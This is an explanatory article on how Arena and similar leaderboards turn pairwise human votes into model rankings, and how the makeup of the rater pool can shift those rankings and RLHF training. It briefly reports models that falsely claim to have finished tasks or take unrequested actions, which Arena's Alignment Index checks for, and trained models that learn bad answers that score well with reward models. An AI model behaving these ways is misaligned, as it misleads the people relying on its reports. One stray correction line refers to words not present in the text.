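# Whose preferences define human-judged AI leaderboards, and how the choice of raters changes rankings

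## How votes between two answers become a ranking of models

An AI leaderboard is a published ranking of AI models, most often large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many leaderboards test models on fixed questions with known answers. Some of the best-known ones instead rank models by the choices of people who read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The most prominent of these is Arena, a public voting site that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later took the name LMArena, and became Arena in January 2026. AI companies also train their models on judgments of this kind.

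A rater is a person who judges model answers, and the rater pool of a leaderboard or dataset is everyone whose judgments it includes. When a request has no single correct answer, such as one for a wedding toast or advice about a difficult landlord, the raters' choices are the only standard. A different pool may therefore produce a different ranking, or reward different behaviour in training. How much the pool matters depends partly on the statistical method used to combine the votes.

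### A single vote

A visitor to Arena types a request, or prompt, and two models answer it under the labels Model A and Model B. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists the four buttons that the visitor then had to choose from: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. The site then draws new models for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Arena's *FAQ* says that votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking, so a voter's loyalty to a brand has little chance to affect it.

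This judgment between two answers is a pairwise vote. In *Chatbot Arena*, the site's founding paper, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they preferred pairwise votes to marks out of ten because they saw no way to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading rubric, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they like better. They also chose not to supply any prompts, so raters write the prompts as well as judging the answers.

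### From votes to scores

The obvious way to rank models is by the share of votes each one wins, but that share depends on the opponents. A model that happened to meet weak rivals would look strong. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor one score and predicts each contest from the difference between two scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ξi − ξj)))

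Here ξi is the score of model i. A computer searches for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, and the zero point is arbitrary. Leaderboards usually show the scores in the units of chess ratings, which Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, write out in this form:

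P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Ri − Rj)/400))

The curve is the same, and one unit of ξ equals about 174 points of R. For a model with a 50-point lead, the exponent is −50/400, or −0.125, and 10 to that power is 0.75. The model therefore wins about 1/1.75, or 57%, of decisive votes, those in which the rater picked a side. A 10-point lead gives 51.4%, a 100-point lead gives 64%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%.

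Suppose model A wins 64 of its 100 votes against model B, which corresponds to a lead of 100 points, and B wins 57 of its 100 votes against model C, a lead of 50. A then leads C by 150 points and should win about 70% of the votes between them, even though the two have not yet been compared. If they are then compared 100 times and A wins only 60, no set of scores can reproduce all three results, so the fitting procedure finds the scores that best fit them together. With C set at 1000, B scores about 1024 and A about 1097.

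| Contest | Votes for the first model | Votes the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 64 of 100 | 60 |
| B against C | 57 of 100 | 53 |
| A against C | 60 of 100 | 64 |

Each model's total wins come out right, but every individual contest is off by about four votes. Real data contain such misfits too. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, whereas the two models' results against other models implied 60.3%. Both figures put the 70B model ahead, but the first implies a gap of about 105 points and the second a gap of about 73.

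### Ties and rejected pairs

The Bradley-Terry formula does not account for ties, which made up 30–40% of contests in the three Arena datasets that Tang and colleagues studied. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes how Arena's founders handled this, by treating a tie as halfway between a win and a loss. This choice changes the scores. If model A wins 45 votes, model B wins 25 and 30 are ties, A has 64% of the decisive votes and a lead of about 102 points. Counting each tie as half a win for each model reduces A's share to 60% and its lead to about 70 points.

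The half-win rule assumes that a tie is evidence that two models are equally good, which Tang and colleagues doubt. They had a language model grade 3,000 Arena prompts for difficulty and subjectivity, and found that draws were about 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' scores made almost no difference. When the researchers stopped updating scores after draws, their predictions of later contests (draws included) improved by a relative 1–3%. The gain is small, but it suggests that some ties come from the prompt. Most models would tie if asked for the capital of France, for example. Some more elaborate formulas have a separate setting for ties, but the two best known, Rao-Kupper and Davidson, still make ties more likely as scores get closer, a link that Tang and colleagues did not find.

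A rater who votes "both are bad" is judging that neither answer was acceptable, not comparing the two. These votes made up 17.1% of the 1.26 million that Chen and colleagues analysed. A scale built from comparisons has no place for them, so whoever computes the ranking has to decide how to count them, and more than one choice is defensible. Early Arena code, which a user quotes in the discussion thread *Human level representation?*, gave them the same half-point as a tie, so two models that had both failed the rater were scored as equals. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a research copy of Arena votes, codes them as 0, the same as a loss.

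### What the margin of error covers

Each Arena score has a confidence interval, a plus-or-minus figure that shows how much the score might have differed with another random batch of votes of the same kind. Until July 2025, Arena estimated this interval by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the votes at random many times and recomputing the scores each time. That month, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena switched to a direct formula that gives nearly identical intervals.

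Arena also publishes a rank spread, the best and worst positions that the intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. LMArena's public ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, includes a worked example using votes from 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1124, and its interval, from about 1118 to 1131, overlapped no other model's, so it was clearly first. xAI's Grok 4 was third with 1093, but its interval ran from 1078 to 1108, so its rank among the ten models listed could be anywhere from second to eighth.

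Arena also corrects for uneven match-ups by giving more weight to rarely seen pairings, and it adopted an improved version of this reweighting in July 2025. The counts are uneven because new models have few votes and because, in its early years, the site deliberately paired models of similar strength more often, as those contests are the hardest to predict. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that researchers there found Bradley-Terry rankings accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons.

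All of these adjustments concern which models met and how often, and they leave the rater pool unchanged. Arena tells visitors in its FAQ that the more they vote, "the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes". Extra votes do make the leaderboard more reliable, because they narrow the intervals. But they make it more representative only if they come from people unlike those already voting. Otherwise they just give a more precise estimate of what the same sort of people like.

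### Style control

People tend to favour long answers with tidy formatting, so a model can gain votes without being more accurate. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes Arena's remedy, called style control. It adds to the formula, alongside the models' scores, the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. Each difference gets its own coefficient, estimated from the same votes. If longer answers win more often whichever model wrote them, the length coefficient accounts for that advantage and the models' scores no longer include it.

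They measure the difference in length relative to the length of the replies, so 20 extra words count for much more between two short replies than between two long ones. Length had by far the largest effect. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

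The adjusted ranking estimates how models would rank if they all wrote in the same style. Its main weakness, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that length and quality can go together. A worked explanation of a maths problem is longer than a bare answer and often better, and the correction may remove some of the credit it earned for being better. The adjustment also uses one length coefficient for the entire pool of raters, so a rater who skims and a rater who wants every detail get the same correction, which fits neither.

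### The missing rater

The formula contains a score for each model and, with style control, terms for how the answers look. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into anonymous contests. For these votes it added a term to correct for raters' tendency to favour the left-hand answer, and another to correct for an advantage that went to models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard with the same basic formula and a correction for loading time. None of these terms accounts for who is voting.

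This omission amounts to assuming that there is one scale of quality and that each vote is a noisy reading of it. Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B. The raters might all have the same taste, with answers varying in quality so that each rater would choose A about six times in ten. Or sixty raters might always prefer A and forty always prefer B. The Bradley-Terry model gives A the same 70-point lead in both cases, but the assumption holds only in the first. In the second, there is hardly any noise. The raters show preference heterogeneity, meaning lasting differences between people in which answers they prefer, and the 70 points measure the relative size of the two groups. If forty raters came from the first group and sixty from the second, B would lead by 70 points.

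Statisticians have a reasonable defence of the simple formula. Chiang and colleagues point out that even when the formula does not hold exactly, the estimates and their intervals remain valid, given enough votes and a suitable calculation of the error. The scores are then the best single-scale summary of how this population of voters chose. This defence works only if the score describes a particular population, and it does not settle which population that should be.

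(Correction: the words "I-scale or no I-scale" in the last sentence are a slip and should be deleted.)

Some procedures do examine individual voters, but to find bad data. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues devised a test that compares a person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flags people who depart too far from the usual pattern. They tried it on 25 users who had typed "hi" a hundred times or entered gibberish. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from people with statistically anomalous patterns because it considers those votes arbitrary. The 2024 test, at least, cannot distinguish someone who clicks at random from someone with settled but unusual tastes. Tang and colleagues mention am-ELO, a variant of the ranking formula that estimates how reliable each rater is. It still treats disagreement as error that some raters make more often than others.

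### The same formula in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce answers that people are predicted to prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual three steps. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers that people have written. They then collect a preference dataset, in which raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and use it to train a reward model, typically a language model modified to output a single number for each answer. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for changing it too much. They include the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and the model being trained can learn to produce bad answers that score well.

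Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, as Bakshi and colleagues note. They score an answer to a particular prompt, whereas Arena scores a model across all prompts, but neither score accounts for who the rater is. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as varying between annotators, yet the standard reward function takes only the prompt and the answer as inputs. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one. The reward model will score the blunt answer about 0.4 higher on the ξ scale. The effect of that difference on the trained model depends on the weight of the penalty. If the two answers start out equally likely and training reaches its mathematical optimum, a weight of 1 yields a model that is blunt 60% of the time. A weight of 0.1 yields one that is blunt 98% of the time, so the 40% almost never get the answer they preferred.

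## Who the raters are

If 60% of raters prefer blunt answers, a model trained on their votes will tend to answer bluntly, so it matters who those raters are. Some are visitors to a public website, some are freelancers trying out a free chat application, and some are contractors whom AI companies pay to label data. How an organiser finds its raters largely determines who is missing.

### Arena's public

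Anyone with a web browser can vote on Arena, and the company does not pay voters. In June 2025 LMArena, as it was then called, told new members that "votes come from intrinsic motivation". But visitors also get free use of models that often cost money elsewhere.

Many of them may come mainly for that. In June 2026 the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors in *$100M in eight months*. Even if every vote came from a separate conversation, only about 12% of conversations would have produced one. Some of the others took place in modes where the visitor chats with a single model and has nothing to compare. Still, the visitor count does not show how many people voted, and those who vote may differ from those who don't.

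The public has also changed quickly. The January 2026 press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million* reported 5 million monthly users across 150 countries, and LMArena wrote that month that its community had grown more than 25-fold in a year. In their 2024 paper, Arena's founders expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. This was not a measurement, and most of today's visitors arrived later. The newcomers may be hobbyists too, but after so much growth, older descriptions of the voters are a poor guide.

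Widely circulated figures for the share of Arena voters who are men, or who work in technology, have no traceable source. Competitors repeat the general idea without numbers. *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025), the post launching Scale AI's rival product, describes the leading public leaderboards as relying on hobbyists. LMArena says its voters include a diverse range of subject-matter experts whom labelling firms could not hire, but it gives no numbers either. Each description could be true of part of the same crowd.

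### What a released vote records

The best public evidence about Arena's voters is their prompts. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* accompanied the release of 140,000 conversations in July 2025 and analysed votes from 17 April to 25 July that year. The prompts were in more than 100 languages, and slightly more than half were in English, compared with 77% in the founders' 2024 paper.

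A language model sorted the prompts into categories, which can overlap:

| Category | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 37.3% |
| Coding | 25.8% |
| Instruction following | 21.0% |
| Conversations of several turns | 17.8% |
| Long queries | 13.5% |
| Creative writing | 11.7% |
| Mathematics | 6.9% |

A quarter of prompts are about code, which is consistent with a technical public but doesn't establish one, since many people outside the software industry now ask chatbots for code. The categories are also approximate. In a small test, the classifier identified only 60% of the prompts that a panel of four larger models had marked as hard, so the real share of hard prompts is probably above the measured 37%, even allowing for false positives. Trends over time are even less reliable. The share of instruction-following prompts appeared to drop sharply, but LMArena traced most of the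 drop to a change of classifier.

Each released vote includes the two models' names, the full conversation, the result, the category labels, and counts of length and formatting, but not the voter's age, gender, education or country. An identifier links votes within one continuous session, which LMArena assumes generally comes from one person. About 70% of votes were the first in their session, but the longest session ran to 118 votes. The identifier does not show whether two sessions belong to the same person, so outside researchers cannot use it to work out how many people cast a given set of votes.

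That leaves the language of the prompt as the main way to divide voters into groups. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, split Arena votes by prompt language into four groups and treated each as a subpopulation of users. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was strongest on the combined votes but did noticeably less well with some language groups. The split shows real variation that the overall score hides. But a Spanish prompt might come from a lawyer in Madrid, a teenager in Bogotá or a student in Ohio, and an English prompt could come from almost anywhere. A split by language also cannot reveal disagreements between men and women, or between old and young, who write in the same language.

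### Arena as a business

Arena started as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. It became a company in 2025 and raised $100 million in seed funding that May. According to its list of announcements, Arena launched its first commercial product, AI Evaluations, on 16 September 2025. The company described the product as an evaluation service for businesses, AI laboratories and developers, with analysis based on feedback from its users.

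According to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), Arena had annualised revenue of $30 million in January 2026, when it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. By the end of June, Angelopoulos reported annualised revenue of over $100 million. In October the company raised another $200 million, at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's chief executive acknowledges that customers pay for what they use, so the income is not recurring as subscription income would be.

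The companies that Arena ranks are thus potential customers for its services. LMArena also tests unreleased models for their developers under code names, and shares some of the data it collects with model providers to help them improve their models. It says that it treats all models the same and leaves the outcome to the voters. Even if it does, this arrangement makes it more important who votes, because the same voters affect a model's published rank, the developer's choice of which version to release, and potentially the data used to improve the next one.

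Commercial demand could also affect whom Arena tries to attract. In its January 2026 funding announcement, LMArena listed "diverse, fresh, and expert-level data" among the things its customers wanted. A software company that wants to know how lawyers rate its model would rather have more lawyers than a sample that mirrors the adult population. Expertise and representativeness are both reasonable aims for a rater pool, but they require recruiting different people.

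Angelopoulos compares taking part in Arena to democracy, writing that "voting is the mechanism that allows us to represent people". The comparison is weak on representation. Unlike an election, Arena has no register of eligible voters and does not limit each person to one vote, so keen visitors can vote dozens of times. It also has no record of who stayed away.

Arena now also publishes measures that do not depend on which answer voters like. Its Agent Arena measures whether models complete long tasks and how often they make things up. In March 2026 it published results from BullshitBench, which tests whether models challenge questions built on nonsense. Across more than 80 models, the share of clear challenges ranged from 2% to 91%. An Alignment Index followed in October. According to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the index checks whether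 models take unrequested actions, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary index, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. Measures like these reduce the influence of voters' tastes, although the public still has some influence when it supplies the tasks.

### Scale's contributors

Scale AI, which supplies labelled data to AI developers, launched SEAL Showdown in September 2025. Showdown's voters come from Outlier, the platform through which Scale hires freelancers to write and judge training data. Gu explains that Scale gives these contributors a free chat application, Playground, for everyday use. The application occasionally prompts them to compare two answers, but they can skip any request or opt out of voting altogether.

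Gu, a product manager at Scale, told Bloomberg for *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) that voting is "voluntary and unpaid", and that contributors see free access to expensive models as a perk. This arrangement resembles Arena's. The main difference is that Scale already knows who its contributors are. It verifies their country, education, profession, language and age, and allows one account per person.

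Scale AI published a breakdown of the pool at launch:

| Attribute | Share of Showdown users |
|---|---|
| Continent | 32% in Asia, 25% in North America, 20% in Europe, 12% in South America, 9% in Africa, 2% in Oceania |
| Age | 23% aged 18 to 24, 35% aged 25 to 34, 22% aged 35 to 44, 12% aged 45 to 54, 7% aged 55 or over |
| Education | 21% graduate, 35% professional, 32% college, 5% high school or below, 6% other |
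| Language | 65% English, 9% Spanish, 4% Japanese, 3% Portuguese, 19% other languages |

Showdown's users are not a cross-section of any country, though Gu calls the resulting rankings representative. Scale AI describes its users as highly educated and predominantly young. People aged 55 and over make up more than a third of American adults but about one in fourteen Showdown users, and only one user in twenty stopped at high school. Judging by the two companies' 2025 figures, the pool is also more English-speaking than Arena's.

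Scale AI reports that 88.6% of users have a college degree and that more than half hold an advanced or professional one, but these figures are based on categories that mix schooling with work. The report's appendix shows that Scale assigned people to these categories using their résumés. The "college" group consists of people currently enrolled in a degree programme. The "professional" group includes anyone who has finished college and works in a professional field, so an accountant with a bachelor's degree counts as holding an advanced or professional degree. The pool is certainly well educated, but a researcher would need the résumés to compare it with census data.

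Scale AI also argues that its voters are casual users rather than enthusiasts, because about 60% of them had voted three times or fewer and people with fewer than 20 votes accounted for 95.3% of the total. This is good evidence that a few prolific voters do not dominate the ranking, but weaker evidence about what sort of people the voters are. Someone who evaluates AI answers for a living is not a typical member of the public, however rarely they vote. Voting is also optional, so the ranking leaves out people who always press skip.

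Scale's breakdown helps with one problem in the Arena data by showing how poorly language can indicate where users live. Nearly a third of Showdown users are in Asia. Japanese, Turkish, Arabic, Korean and Indonesian together account for 10% of users, and all the languages too small to list account for another 9%. Even if all of those users lived in Asia, at least 13% of all Showdown users would be people in Asia writing in English or another European language. Sorting Showdown's votes by prompt language would group most of these people with Americans and Britons. The same may well be true of Arena's voters.

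Scale's published breakdown also does not cover gender, ethnicity or political views. Scale reports results only for segments with at least 100 distinct users. This protects privacy, but it makes the smallest groups, such as older voters in a less common language, the least likely to get their own ranking.

### The contractors behind training data

Leaderboard voters choose their own prompts and take part when they like. Preference datasets for training have mostly come from hired workers who follow instructions and have their work checked. The most detailed early account of these workers is in OpenAI's *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

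OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and through Scale AI. Its screening test scored candidates partly on how closely their rankings of answers and their flags for sensitive content matched those of OpenAI's researchers. The test made the data more consistent, but it also selected for people who already shared the researchers' judgments. The company could not legally hire by demographic group, so it tried to get wider coverage by asking candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech about.

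Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Nearly three quarters were under 35, about nine in ten had a university degree, and the numbers of men and women were roughly equal. Each reply accounts for about five percentage points, so these figures are rough. They still show that the first widely known model trained this way did not learn from a typical group of Americans, or of any other nationality.

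After screening and with shared instructions, these raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Most comparisons had only one rater because of cost, so the dataset usually records one person's choice where a colleague might well have chosen differently. Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the particular people they had hired. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT's answers at about the same rate as those who had. That is somewhat reassuring, but both groups came from the same suppliers, so the check could not show how people from a very different background would have voted.

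Anthropic gave its raters more freedom. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes leaving the meaning of "helpful" and "harmless" largely to the intuition of crowdworkers recruited through Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Anthropic's researchers agreed with these workers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Looser instructions leave more room for both the raters' own values and carelessness, and the agreement rate doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from each.

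*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a companion paper by Ganguli and colleagues (2022), describes the workforce in more detail. The 324 workers, all in the United States and 307 of them from Mechanical Turk, tried to provoke a model into harmful replies and picked the more harmful of two answers at each turn. Mechanical Turk workers received $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, and Upwork workers received $20 an hour. Most of the 115 who filled in a demographic survey were white. Two leading laboratories therefore trained their assistants in the same year on the judgments of quite different groups, one largely from South and Southeast Asia and the other entirely from the United States.

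OpenAI's more recent disclosures cover groups assembled for particular purposes, not its general labelling workforce, so they don't update the 2022 information about that workforce. In 2025 it described the 262 physicians who helped create HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. Between them, they had practised in 60 countries. The same year, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave.

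Showdown gives indirect evidence about that workforce today. Outlier's contributors do the kind of work that OpenAI's contractors did in 2022, and some of those contractors came from Scale. Both groups appear to be young and highly educated. The resemblance is only suggestive, because Scale's figures cover the contributors who use its chat application, not everyone who labels data for a given model.

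### The pools compared

Other projects aim to record who their raters are or to reach a different public. PRISM is a 2024 academic study of people in 75 countries, HUMAINE is a leaderboard from the survey company Prolific, and compar:IA is a comparison site run by the French government.

| Pool | Recruitment | Pay | Attributes recorded | Likely gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Open website | None; free use of models | In released votes, prompt language but no personal details | People who do not seek out new AI models; the size of other gaps is unknown |
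| Scale Showdown | Freelancers on Scale's Outlier platform | None for votes; free use of models | Country, education, profession, language, age | Older people, people without higher education, people outside AI data work |
| OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors (2022) | Upwork and Scale AI, with a screening test | Paid | Voluntary survey with 19 replies | Older people, most nationalities, people who disagreed with the researchers |
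| Anthropic's crowdworkers (2022) | Mechanical Turk and Upwork | Paid by task or by hour | Survey with 115 replies in the red-teaming study | People outside the United States, people who do not do online piecework |
| PRISM | Prolific's survey panel | Paid | Detailed personal profile, including age, gender, ethnicity, religion and country | People who do not speak English or take online surveys |
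| HUMAINE | Prolific's survey panel | Paid | Age, ethnicity, politics, country | People outside the United States and Britain, people who do not take online surveys |
| compar:IA | Open website | None; free use of models | Prompt language but no personal profile | People who do not speak French |

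## How the mix of voters changes a ranking

Gaps in a rater pool affect a ranking only if the missing people would have voted differently. If they would have, changing the mix of raters can change which model comes first, even if no individual rater changes their mind.

### The same opinions in different proportions

Suppose younger raters choose model A over model B 60% of the time, and older raters choose A 40% of the time. If younger raters cast 80% of the votes, A wins 56% (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%) and leads by about 42 Elo points. If they cast 30% of the votes, A wins 46% and trails by about 28 points.

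| Votes from younger raters | A's share of votes | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 70 points |
| 80% | 56% | 42 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 46% | −28 points |
| 0% | 40% | −70 points |

With 10,000 votes, the margin of error would be about 7 points on either site, so both results would look conclusive.

The mix can reverse the order of two models only when the groups disagree about which is better. If younger raters chose A over B 75% of the time and older raters 55%, the groups would differ by 20 percentage points, but A would win with any mix. Its lead would range from 35 rating points with only older raters to 191 with only younger ones. On a leaderboard with dozens of models, a third model's score may fall within that range, so the mix could still change A's rank.

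Organisers who know each rater's group can correct the mix by post-stratification, which means reweighting the results so that each group counts in proportion to its share of a target population, such as the one recorded in a census. For a population that is 30% young, this would turn the 56% in the example into 46%. Prolific's HUMAINE leaderboard works this way, and *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) gives its formula, which adjusts for raters' age, ethnicity and politics. Nobody can reweight Arena's released votes this way, because they don't include these details.

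### Why close scores make the mix matter more

Near an even split, each additional percentage point in a model's share of the votes adds about seven points to its rating. If two groups differ by 20 percentage points, as in the example, shifting 10% of the votes from one group to the other changes the model's share by two percentage points, or about 14 rating points. That is enough to reverse a 10-point lead but not a 100-point lead.

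Leads at the top of Arena are small. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) report that only about 50 points separated the top 50 models on 4 May 2026. By Arena's formula, the top model would beat the fiftieth in about 57% of decisive votes (the paper gives 53%, which is too low). If the scores were evenly spaced, neighbours would be about one point apart, and a model that gained 14 points on the rest would pass about 14 of them. This gives only a sense of scale, because real scores are not evenly spaced and a new mix of voters would move many models at once.

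Moondra and colleagues also count how many votes cancel out, pairing each vote for one model with a vote for its opponent in the same matchup. In a release of about 89,000 votes on 52 models, 72% of decisive votes cancelled. They see this as a sign that the overall ranking hides conflicting preferences. The figure is weak evidence for that by itself, because raters with identical tastes could produce it too. If one model gave the better answer 64% of the time, their votes would split 64 to 36, and 72 of every 100 would cancel.

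### Two votes out of 57,477

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searched for small sets of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's top model. In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) moved OpenAI's GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of the same model. Removing three votes changed the top five.

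Because testing every combination of votes would take far too long, the researchers estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, deleted the votes that contributed most, and recomputed all the scores exactly. Any reversal they report is therefore real, though the search may miss others. Both deleted votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have an unusually large effect on a Bradley-Terry score because the formula gives them a low probability.

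They ran the same check on other comparison sites and on two sports:

| Data | Removed to change the leader | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Arena, votes by AI judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (web design) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
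| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis matches | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In slides for ICLR 2026, Huang and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data can overturn it. Among the AI leaderboards, only MT-bench passes this test. They suggest this is because it uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. It also compares only six models, which may leave larger gaps between them.

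This worst-case test does not show that demographics affect the ranking, because it selects votes for their effect on the result, regardless of who cast them. Deleting two votes at random would almost never change the leader. This kind of fragility also appears in basketball results and in votes by AI judges, so it does not require raters who differ from one another. Showing a demographic effect would require votes labelled by group and a ranking that changed when the groups' proportions changed.

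The study does show that a small change can replace the leader when scores are this close. Arena's published rank spreads only partly address this problem. When Huang and colleagues tested rankings that account for the intervals, in some cases a model lost sole first place after they removed a small fraction of the votes.

### Identical totals from different populations

Even an exact count of how a whole population would vote on every pair of models leaves out important information about its preferences. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary populations choosing among six models, A to F. In both populations, for any two models, 60% of people prefer the one that comes earlier in the alphabet. The Bradley-Terry model therefore produces the same scores for both populations and ranks the models A, B, C, D, E, F.

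In one population, 60% of people rank the models from A to F, and the other 40% rank them in exactly the opposite order. The other population has ten groups of equal size, each with its own order, but all ten put F fourth.

| | Two camps | Ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share preferring A to F | 60% | 60% |
| Favourite model | A for 60%, F for 40% | A for 50%, B for 30%, C for 20% |
| Position of F | Last for 60%, first for 40% | Fourth for everyone |
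| Share whose favourite is A, B or C | 60% | 100% |

Suppose people try the leaderboard's top three models and keep the one they like best. Everyone in the ten-group population finds their favourite, but for 40% of the two-camp population, the top three are the models they like least and their favourite is at the bottom.

Vote totals do not record which votes came from the same person. In the two-camp population, everyone who prefers F to A also prefers F to B, but in the ten-group population, nobody who prefers F to A does. Asking each person for both judgments would therefore immediately show which population they came from, while collecting one vote per person never would, however many people voted. Arena has had few votes per person. As Aiyer and Shao (2026) note in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, the site's founders had 240,000 votes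 from 90,000 users in January 2024, an average of fewer than three each.

Haghtalab and colleagues turn the example into a test called local stability. A top three fails if more than a third of people prefer the same excluded model to all three. For a top four, the threshold is more than a quarter, and so on. In the two-camp population, the top three fails because 40% of people prefer F to all three models. One of the proposed methods for ranking models on behalf of several groups is also based on this test.

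To see whether real rankings might fail, Haghtalab and colleagues simulated a population from 140,000 Arena votes. Using the 20 highest-ranked models and the 20 largest prompt categories, they created a group of simulated users for each category, with preferences scattered around that category's ranking. When users stayed close to their group's ranking, Bradley-Terry's top four and top five both failed. With more scatter, only the top five failed. With a great deal of scatter, nothing failed, because no large group agreed closely enough to be left out. This shows that the problem can arise with differences of a realistic size. However, the groups represent kinds of task rather than kinds of people, and the researchers chose the amount of scatter.

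### What one score measures when raters differ

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that influences people's judgments but is missing from the inputs of the model trained on them. The rater's identity is hidden context in any ordinary leaderboard or reward model. The raters' instructions and the time of year can also be hidden context.

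They prove that, with unlimited votes and every pair compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the options by Borda count. This is an old voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate scores a point for every rival placed below it. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
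| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B ranks first, although most raters put A first and A beats each of the others by 60 votes to 40. A fitted Bradley-Terry score puts B about 53 points ahead of A, which implies that B would win 58% of the votes between them, but B actually wins 40%. The result still depends on the mix of raters, but adding C to the comparison raises the share of raters who must favor A for it to rank first from more than half to more than two thirds.

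The ranking also depends on how often each pair is compared. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) that when no set of scores fits the votes exactly, the procedure finds the closest fit, weighting each pair by how often raters compared it. If raters compared A with B ten times as often as they compared either with C, A would lead by about 54 points. Arena gives extra weight to rarely seen pairings, which moves its ranking back towards the Borda result.

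Borda count does not account for how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' votes. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US federal grant for students from low-income families. In an example with invented numbers, 80% of customers rate general advice 6 out of 10 for usefulness and grant information 5, while the other 20% rate them 2 and 10. Grant information has the higher average rating, 6.0 against 5.2, but general advice wins 80% of the votes. RLHF would then train the chatbot to mention the grant less.

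Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking still generally agrees with average usefulness if hidden differences scatter people's opinions of every answer independently and to the same degree. The two can disagree when some answers divide people more than others. They also prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons when the context is hidden. Average usefulness is not clearly the right goal either, since a few people with extreme preferences could then outweigh everyone else.

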